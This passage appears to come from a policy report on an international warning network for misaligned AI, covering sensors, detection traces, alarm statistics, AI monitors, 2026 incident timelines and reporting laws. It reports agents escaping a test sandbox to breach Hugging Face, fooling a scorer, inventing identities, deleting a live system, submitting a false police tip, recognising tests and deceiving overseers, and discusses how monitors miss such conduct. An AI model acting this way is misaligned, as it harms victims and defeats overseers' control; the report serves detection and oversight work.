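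These groups still write reports for people, but they also exchange indicators, which are short records that software can use directly. An indicator typically contains a pattern to search for, such as the internet address of an attacker's server, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It also gives the time when the pattern becomes valid, and often includes a description of the threat and a confidence rating. A colour marking shows how widely the recipient may share it, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The sender chooses the colour, so originator control applies here too.

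A company can feed an indicator into its firewall and block the attacker's server before any employee has read about the attack. The transfer can take seconds. Most of the delay comes earlier, while someone recognises the attack and works out which pattern identifies it. Attackers can also make an old indicator useless by changing servers or altering a file, and a capable AI system could presumably do this faster than a human gang.

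In 2016, the United States created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary cyber threat exchange for government agencies, companies and foreign partners. The figures below come from a 2025 audit by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. They count both indicators and defensive measures.

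| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of items shared depends little on the number of participants. Between 2021 and 2022 the exchange lost only 15 participants but more than 90% of its volume. The volume fell mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, The Record reported. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so those figures may include data from many organisations, but the exchange would lose all of their contributions at once if the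 platform left.

Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. A previous audit, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The auditors have attributed the poor quality partly to how few participants shared indicators. The 10 participants who gave their views in the 2025 audit called the system useful, but the auditors had approached 135, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply.

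Most members have reason to prefer receiving threat information to sharing it. A company that reports an attack spends staff time, may reveal a weakness and may worry about being sued, while most of the benefit goes to others. The American law behind the exchange gives companies legal protection when they share, and officials expected companies to share less if the law lapsed.

A few good contributors can still serve everyone in an exchange, as American satellites do for missile warning, but the exchange then depends on each of them staying. A network for AI warnings would probably have the same weakness at first, because a few companies run the most advanced systems. Adding more governments would spread its warnings further, but the supply of warnings would depend mainly on those companies remaining willing to report.

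## What a warning network could observe of misaligned AI

A warning network can share only what its members record. Several kinds of organisation record what AI systems do, but each would usually have evidence of only part of an incident.

### The possible sensors

| Sensor | What it can record | Who owns it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal monitoring | A model's instructions, written reasoning and actions | AI companies | Models that other people run themselves, and records that nobody examines |
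| Inference providers | Who uses a model, when and how much, and sometimes what they ask it | Cloud and AI companies | Models on private hardware |
| Cloud billing | Unusual spending or use of computing power | Cloud companies and their customers | Small amounts, and stolen computing power until the victim notices |
| Victims' networks | Break-ins, stolen passwords and altered files | Any organisation under attack | Whether the intruder was an AI system, and abuse of legitimate access |
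| Public transcripts | Conversations and agent sessions that users post online | Users and social media companies | Anything that users do not notice or do not post |
| Incident databases | Published accounts of harm | Charities, researchers and international organisations | Technical incidents that never reach the news |

Developers have the most detailed view because they can read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but they have to review it to notice a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July 2026. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had existed for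 about three months before Anthropic found it.

Inference providers, the companies whose computers run AI models for customers, are the next best source. An agent that relies on a leading model must send a request to one of a few providers for every step of its reasoning. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that watching traffic to these providers was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". However, a network operator who sees only the connection learns little, since ordinary software contacts the same providers all day. The provider can see more, though some let business customers turn off logging of what they send and receive.

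Billing records are useful mainly for catching large operations. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, costing about $75. One such agent would be hard to spot among a cloud company's customers. A system could also steal computing power, and the unusual bill would then go to the victim.

Victims often have the first evidence that something is wrong, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But one expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said corporate security teams do not record whether an attack involves AI, because this makes no difference to how they stop it. A warning network would probably have to ask them to start recording it.

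Incident databases are the easiest source to share but the slowest. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs one to give policymakers evidence about the harm AI causes. The AI Incident Database, run by a charity, has numbered its entries up to at least 1,697. That entry is about a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, which is human misuse, not misaligned AI. Such databases rely heavily on news reports, and an incident can take anywhere from days to months to appear in them.

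### Models on private hardware

The view from outside depends greatly on where an agent runs. Bollinger and colleagues compare four arrangements:

- A company runs the agent in its own cloud account. Outsiders see almost nothing unless records leak.
- A supplier builds the agent into a product. The supplier can compare its behaviour across hundreds of customers, while each customer sees only its own.
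- The agent acts on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a model in the cloud. Its connections to the provider are visible in principle.
- The agent and the model both run on the owner's hardware. The traces visible from outside are close to zero.

The last arrangement is possible because some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Bollinger and colleagues cite a count of 8,608 collections of such models that people had modified to weaken their safety training, with 43.1 million downloads in total. No provider sees the requests sent to a downloaded model, and no cloud company has billing records for its use.

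Several interviewees were not very worried about this. Leading models need at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more. One software engineer said that models that run on a home computer costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". This is only partly reassuring, because the model that spread across four countries in the Palisade experiment was a small one, and armies and large companies can afford the bigger machines. If a ministry's secret system went wrong, the ministry might have the only records until the system affected someone else's network.

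### What users have posted

The largest public collection of evidence comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory searches the social network X for posts in which users share transcripts of AI systems behaving badly. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first results.

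The project looks for scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. Software collects posts that contain certain keywords and either a screenshot or a link to a conversation. It then discards the irrelevant posts and scores the rest out of 9. A case counts as an incident if it scores at least 5, and the researchers merge reports of the same event. Conversation links are better evidence because users cannot alter the linked conversation. Screenshots are easier to fake but can show an agent working outside a chat window.

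From October 2025 to March 2026, the researchers collected 183,420 transcripts and identified 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9 times over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7 times, so users' growing interest in the subject seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. Some incidents involved agents getting around safeguards and deleting important files, but none was catastrophic. Common Dreams, an American news site, reports that the deceptions were largely "low-stakes".

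The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

These figures do not show whether AI systems have become more likely to misbehave, because people were also giving agents more work and the Observatory does not know how many sessions went well. Some of July's increase may have come from users who had read about the Hugging Face intrusion and started looking harder for misbehavior. The count is still useful as a warning, since a sudden jump involving one model would give a government reason to call its developer. It is much less useful for comparing countries, because it depends on who uses X.

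### Twelve traces and fourteen experts

Bollinger and colleagues asked which traces of an uncontrolled AI system an outsider could realistically find. They spent twelve weeks reviewing research and interviewing 14 specialists in AI security, cybersecurity, open-source investigation and related fields, under a rule that let them use the specialists' comments without attribution.

They considered two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer, acquires money and computing power, and copies itself. In June 2026 they judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this would require. The second, institutional compromise, needs no new abilities. An organisation gives an agent access to important systems, and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended while still giving explanations that satisfy its supervisors. They give a small-scale real example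 from Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage.

They rated twelve traces for feasibility, meaning how reliably an analyst could detect the trace, and for value, meaning how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
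| Users' transcripts of AI systems that disobey, manipulate or pursue their own goals | High | High |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
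| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public software collections, and leaks from unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports in incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up their infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Strange chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
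| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The paper's summary lists three priorities: collecting users' transcripts, tracing unexpected connections and copies (including traffic to inference providers), and comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does. A later chapter lists transcripts, excessive or mismatched work, and provider traffic. Transcripts come first in both lists. Shaffer Shane, who helped create the Observatory, advised the project, so the high rating for transcripts is not an entirely independent endorsement of his method.

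The second trace could help distinguish AI systems from human attackers, who have limited time and do no more than they need to. An AI system might disguise an entire program where a person would change a few lines, or use the skills of a state intelligence agency for something petty. The three experts interviewed about behaviour agreed that this kind of output was the most reliable sign. The Hugging Face intrusion a month later fits the description, since the agents combined several serious attacks to solve a test problem. But three experts are a small sample, and the "high" feasibility rating seems generous for outsiders, who can examine an agent's work only if the victim or operator allows it.

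The experts disagreed about how to search for unfamiliar threats. One recommended defining normal behaviour and flagging everything else. Another, an engineer who had worked in security operations, said of years of attempts to automate this, "we never really succeeded at that". Lists of known attack patterns had worked better in the engineer's experience, but nobody can write such a list for a threat that has hardly occurred. A third thought trying to tell agents from humans by their technical traces was futile and would look for harmful results instead.

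Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body to do this work, but they write that open-source intelligence "cannot, on its own, detect loss of control in real time", because many of the most revealing records belong to companies. They consider institutional compromise the more urgent threat, but it is the one outsiders are least able to see, because the agent is already inside and has permission to be there. Outsiders might notice the effects months later in purchasing records. To catch the compromise in progress, someone inside the institution would have to compare what the agent was doing with what its managers wanted.

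### When observations amount to a warning

Bollinger and colleagues suggest where to look for traces, and IST's five-level scale, published in February 2026, is a way of judging how serious the findings are. The scale uses seven indicators: scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system learned a wrong goal that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. In one experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Drift is a gradual loss of alignment while people are using a system.

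Level 0 is a baseline below the five levels, at which nobody has observed any indicator. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. The higher levels depend on both how common the incidents are and how many indicators occur together. Level 3's description includes two or more indicators in the same system or context, and Level 4's includes three or more in a single case.

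The incidents of summer 2026 were the first serious test of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology rated them Level 2, reasoning that the behaviour had spread beyond tests and that the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. But it also found deception and manipulation in one incident, in which an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. With three indicators, that incident could count as Level 3 or even Level 4 on a literal reading of the February text.

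The scale joins its criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of them a situation must meet. The four questions in the health regulations are just as vague individually, but a counting rule requires a report when two of the answers are yes. If a shared alarm were set to sound at Level 3, governments would have to argue about whether it should have sounded in August. A counting rule would shorten such arguments, though it would not end all of them.

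IST acknowledges three problems that no scale can fix. Loss of control may happen in ways nobody has listed, AI systems may already be widely used by the time the evidence reaches Level 4, and these systems may act faster than people can respond.

### What pooling adds

Weak evidence can become fairly strong when several observers pool it. Each new report multiplies the odds that a threat is real by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the threat is real than if it is not.

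Suppose the chance that a dangerous AI system is spreading is 1 in 1,000 before any report arrives, so the odds are 1 to 999. One government then receives a report that is ten times more likely if the threat is real than if it is not. The odds become 10 to 999, or about 1%, and the government would probably do little. A second independent report of the same strength raises the chance to about 9%, and a third raises it to about 50%. If three governments each had one of these reports and kept it to themselves, all three would think the threat very unlikely, even though the combined reports would give them good reason to act.

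Pooling also increases the chance that someone notices a threat. If thirty states each have a 10% chance of detecting a real threat in a given month, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 96%. But pooling makes false alarms more likely too. If each state has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a month without a threat, the chance that at least one does so is 26%, or about three months of every year.

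A network can reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one state to report. The last column of the table below again starts from a chance of 1 in 1,000.

| Alarm sounds when | Chance of an alarm if the threat is real | Chance of an alarm if there is none | Chance that the threat is real after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one state reports | 96% | 26% | 0.4% |
| At least two report | 82% | 4% | 2% |
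| At least three report | 59% | 0.3% | 15% |

The last figure is well below 50% because the lack of reports from the other states is also evidence. If exactly three of the thirty report, and the other 27 were looking just as hard and saw nothing, the chance of a real threat is about 7%. A warning centre therefore needs to know who was watching as well as who raised the alarm. Nuclear test monitors know which of their stations are working, but a country that reports nothing about AI may have nobody looking.

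These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the error rates of real AI sensors. They also depend on the reports being independent, which is the weakest assumption for AI.

If three governments pass on the same company's report, they have only one piece of evidence, and the chance that the threat is real stays at 1%. Even a 10% chance that all three are relying on the same company lowers the probability of a real threat from 50% to about 1%. This is because three separate false alarms would fall in the same month only about once in a million months, while a shared mistake would produce three false reports about once in 1,000 months.

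The benefit of having thirty states watching disappears in the same way if they all rely on one company's monitoring. Together they would detect the threat with a probability of 10%, the same as one state alone. The false-alarm rate would also fall back to 1%, but each false alarm would come from thirty governments at once and look like overwhelming proof.

Shared sources are easy to overlook. The News International published two articles about the Observatory's July figures on the same day. The second, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), credits findings that had gone to The Guardian. An analyst who counted press reports could have mistaken the two articles for separate confirmations, although both relied on one dataset. Intelligence services make the problem worse when they disguise their sources. A network could partly solve it by giving each original source a code,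 so that members could see when two reports shared a source without learning its identity.

### Why AI has no seismic wave

Misaligned AI has no agreed signature, unlike a large underground explosion, which seismologists everywhere know how to recognise. Definitions of loss of control vary so much that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, set them aside and collected 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works. Each scenario would leave different traces, and some might leave very few.

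Seismologists could also study thousands of earthquakes and many known explosions before they had to judge a suspicious event. Analysts of AI have only a handful of confirmed incidents, nearly all from systems being tested. What counts as normal behaviour for a model will also keep changing, because each new generation works differently and people keep finding new uses for them.

Intent is also hard to observe. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that observers can see what a system does but cannot detect its goals. Many cases will mix human and AI intent, for instance when a person sets a broad task and the agent chooses a method that nobody authorised. An investigator would usually need the operator's instructions and the agent's records to establish what happened, and a company can keep both private.

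Some dramatic reports will also be false. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people were running or directing many of the accounts. AI companies can gain attention from alarming stories about their own products, so analysts should be as suspicious of these stories as of any interested party's claims.

An AI system may change its behaviour because it is being watched. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found signs that its model Mythos Preview had considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. These signs were most common in the scenarios most relevant here, such as those involving resistance to shutdown. An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo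 Research found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well when it is not observed.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an American group that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to conceal this, but in none did it effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its records. An agent that had done so might never have entered the catalogue. Still, the logs have so far been more trustworthy than the systems' own accounts of what they did, so they are worth protecting. This advantage may be shrinking. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss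 of control has not kept up with the systems' abilities.

### When the monitors are AI systems too

People cannot read all these records in time, so Bollinger and colleagues conclude that any workable network must use AI to screen them first. Hugging Face has already used AI this way, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intrusion.

Automatic monitoring still leaves people with many false alarms to check, because real incidents are rare. Suppose an AI monitor had checked Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, caught all six bad ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 200 would have been correct. Checking every flag would have taken people about 236 hours, at ten minutes each.

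Bollinger and colleagues argue that this use of AI is acceptable as long as software only sorts the evidence and people make the judgements. But they also cite reports of military officers who approved an AI system's choice of targets in as little as twenty seconds. Analysts who have dismissed a thousand false alarms may spend no longer on the next alarm. The monitor would then in effect be making the decision, with human approval only a formality.

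AI monitors also bring back the problem of shared sources. If thirty states used the same model to read their logs, they would probably all overlook the same things, even if each state had its own sensors. In the extreme case where the states used only two models and every copy of a model made the same mistakes, their combined chance of detecting a threat would be 19% instead of 96%.

An AI monitor might not report what it finds. Bollinger and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models moved copies of other models to prevent their deletion and deceived human overseers. One of their experts also suggested that copies of the same model inside and outside an organisation could work together. There is no evidence that a monitor has protected another system this way in a real incident, but it would be unwise to rely on a model alone to monitor its own copies.

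Defenders might still have an advantage, because complex operations leave traces in many places. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that this may limit how much activity a system can hide from opponents who also have powerful models, but no one has tested the hypothesis at scale. A network could at least test its own monitors by planting known examples of bad behaviour in the records and counting how many each monitor found. It could also have people read a random sample of the records no monitor had flagged, and it could use models from several developers as monitors, including some from rival countries. American and Chinese models may share some blind spots, since they learn from much of the same text, but each government would be more likely to believe a warning that its own model had confirmed.

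## Who knew what, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

For about a week in July 2026, two companies each held part of the evidence about the same attack. Hugging Face, whose platform lets developers share AI models and data, knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but not whose agents they were. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. It had their messages and reasoning on its own computers but did not know that they had attacked anyone.

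### The intrusion, date by date

The table relies mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the victim's first public notice. Asterisks mark dates that are uncertain or that differ between accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Who had evidence | What it was | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April to 12 May* | OpenAI | Records of agents leaving files, and then a message for other agents, on an internal service | No known reaction |
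| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents using a shared message board and going online without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | OpenAI's responders | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of the service | Repaired it, told its maker about a flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July |
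| 8–13 July* | OpenAI and, from 11 July, Hugging Face | The agents' messages at one company, traces of the break-in at the other | OpenAI did not notice the attack |
| About 13 July* | Hugging Face | Signs of an intrusion by AI agents | Contained it and, by 16 July, reported it to law enforcement |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face's notice, with the model still unknown | OpenAI asked on 16 or 17 July* whether the attack had affected its own data |
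| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about its agents' activity inside its own network | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Matching credentials and other traces | Realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's disclosure that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI's account begins on 8 May, but its own list of events includes a file an agent left on 20 April. OpenAI dates the agents' return to the internet to 8 July. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face traced the campaign from 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face's notice, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so 13 July is an estimate of the detection date.

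OpenAI's report dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff.

A more important difference concerns the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board after the outage in early July, but OpenAI's later report states that the leaders of its incident response did not know the board existed. Both accounts can be true if engineers removed the messages without telling those leaders what they had found.

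OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is easy to misread because OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice, and activity outside the attack on Hugging Face triggered it.

### How long each step took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees the first signs (about 26 May) | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | 46 days |
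| Agents enter | Hugging Face detects them (about 13 July) | 2 days |
| Hugging Face detects them | It publishes its notice (16 July) | 3 days |
| It publishes its notice | OpenAI recognises its own role (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI recognises its role | It tells the public (21 July) | 1 day |

More than four-fifths of these 56 days had passed before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so better communication between the companies could have shortened only a fairly small part of the delay.

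Even the short delays were long compared with how fast the agents moved. They went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

Working out what the agents wanted took much longer. In July, OpenAI believed they were looking for answers to the hacking test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The researchers published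 this finding on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. Hugging Face could not have discovered it from its own records because OpenAI held the agents' reasoning.

### Which governments heard, and from whom

Hugging Face was the first to tell the authorities. In its notice of 16 July, the company said it had reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies" but did not name them or say when it had done so. Those agencies would have learned that an unknown AI system had attacked the company, but not that the system belonged to OpenAI.

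OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its public disclosure, according to one anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). If the briefing covered OpenAI's responsibility, it must have taken place on 20 or 21 July, because OpenAI had not known of it earlier. The Star's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed.

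Congress had less information. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing. They complained that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time.

OpenAI's disclosure and its technical report do not mention notifying any foreign government. There may have been private calls, but on the public evidence, other governments learned that OpenAI was responsible when everyone else did. Even the American briefing seems to have been voluntary, at least under state law. Mission Local reported that a California official later testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

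### What a shared channel would have changed

The two companies connected their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

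The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some of theirs on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. With the account and the server name as well, a coincidence was very unlikely.

A shared channel could have produced the match sooner. Cyber threat exchanges already carry digital fingerprints of malicious files, and the same method could work for stolen credentials. Hugging Face would convert each credential into a short code that does not reveal it, and send the codes to all members. Each member's software would search its own records for credentials that produce the same codes. The agents had posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board inside OpenAI on 11 July, so a search that covered the board could have found them as soon as the codes arrived.

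If Hugging Face had sent the codes with its public notice, OpenAI could have recognised its role on 16 July instead of 20 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack. But OpenAI could have stopped the tests before 19 July, when its agents took over part of its own network.

A hotline between the companies would probably not have been enough. They were in contact by 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a customer worried about its own data. It did not suspect its own agents, so it had no reason to send evidence about them. Members of a warning network would therefore have to search their own systems for every serious indicator, even when they believe they had no part in the incident.

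The channel would also have to accept material that looks dangerous. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to run a Chinese model on its own computers instead.

Public warnings can also lead other companies to search their records. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin the review that found three incidents in July. Meta disclosed a similar case around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

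Anthropic's first search missed some records, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. They contained a fourth incident from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Software picked out 9.2 million for an AI model to review, and the model found no further cases as serious as the first four. An earlier warning from OpenAI might have prompted these searches sooner, but other companies would still have had to search thoroughly.

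### The warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

A shared channel would not have helped with the signals that OpenAI saw but did not act on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June is the clearest case. Monitoring detected the activity, and responders correctly traced it to agents using an improvised message board. But on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board more than a week later.

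OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for. Alerts also help only if people act on them, which they did not do in June.

Most of the evidence about these missed signals comes from OpenAI. METR (2026) reviewed mostly the events of 7–13 July, so its investigation does not independently confirm who knew what in May and June. OpenAI has little reason to invent such failures, but it could have left some out.

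On 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken control of the internal service, OpenAI told the company that makes the software about the flaw the agents had used. Software companies have long reported flaws to one another, so the staff knew whom to tell and what to send. OpenAI's report describes no comparable warning to other companies about how the agents had behaved.

A practice of reporting near misses (incidents that cause little harm but reveal a failure that could have caused much more) might have filled this gap. If OpenAI had reported the events of early July to other AI companies, Hugging Face would have had about five days to prepare, though it would not have known that it was the target. A more useful clue came on 26 May, when agents in a separate run used exposed user credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the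 July attack, but if it had reported the incident, Hugging Face would have known that OpenAI's agents were already using other people's accounts there.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case began on 18 July, when OpenAI still did not know what its agents had done. Anthropic was running Claude Haiku 4.5 in an automated exercise in which the model invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

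The site's filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* reports, and published its findings two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Going by the dates, the delay was 81 days, nearly three months, counting both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police.

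The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that, in another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

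Matching evidence would not have helped here, because the police had no reason to suspect that an AI system had written a message in their spam folder. Only a search of Anthropic's own records could have revealed what its model had done, because no one else had a record of it. Once Anthropic had found the tip, a shared channel could have helped it tell the police sooner, but it already knew whom to contact.

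Few governments would want an international alarm over one spam message, but a pattern of models submitting false information to public agencies would be more useful to know about, even if each case was harmless. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable in a public report, but it makes it harder for other agencies to check whether they have the same problem. A trusted warning centre could give those agencies the technical details privately.

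### How far these cases generalise

Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility ten days after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, while Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about a harmless form. Companies may investigate serious incidents faster, or OpenAI may have been unable to ignore the intrusion because Hugging Face had detected it.

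The cases show that a developer can have the decisive evidence for weeks without recognising it, and that two companies can match their evidence quickly once they compare it. In other cases, someone other than the developer or the victim may notice first. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, a website its users can edit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

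Both incidents also happened under unusually favourable conditions. The developers were American companies running tests, they still had their records, and they chose to publish what they found, which others might not do. Hugging Face and OpenAI trusted each other enough to compare stolen credentials on the day OpenAI found them. A Chinese laboratory and an American government department might not trust each other enough to do that, even if each had half of the evidence.

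## Who must warn whom about AI incidents today

Several laws and agreements now cover warnings about AI incidents. Most provide only for a company to report to a regulator in one jurisdiction. The table lists the main ones.

| Channel | Who sends | Who receives | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the code |
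| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The state government | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Threats, flaws and worrying capabilities | None published |
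| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed | One another | A serious incident | None |
| US–China channel | Either government | The other | A serious incident, so far undefined | None published |

None of these channels requires a government to warn a foreign rival within a set time. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as reportable.

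### From companies to regulators

The EU's AI Act defines four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

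The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and this rule probably matters more than the length of the period. OpenAI did not recognise its role in the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, although its records had contained evidence for weeks. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI could have met the code's deadline by reporting on 25 July, four days after it told the public.

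California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury;
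- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

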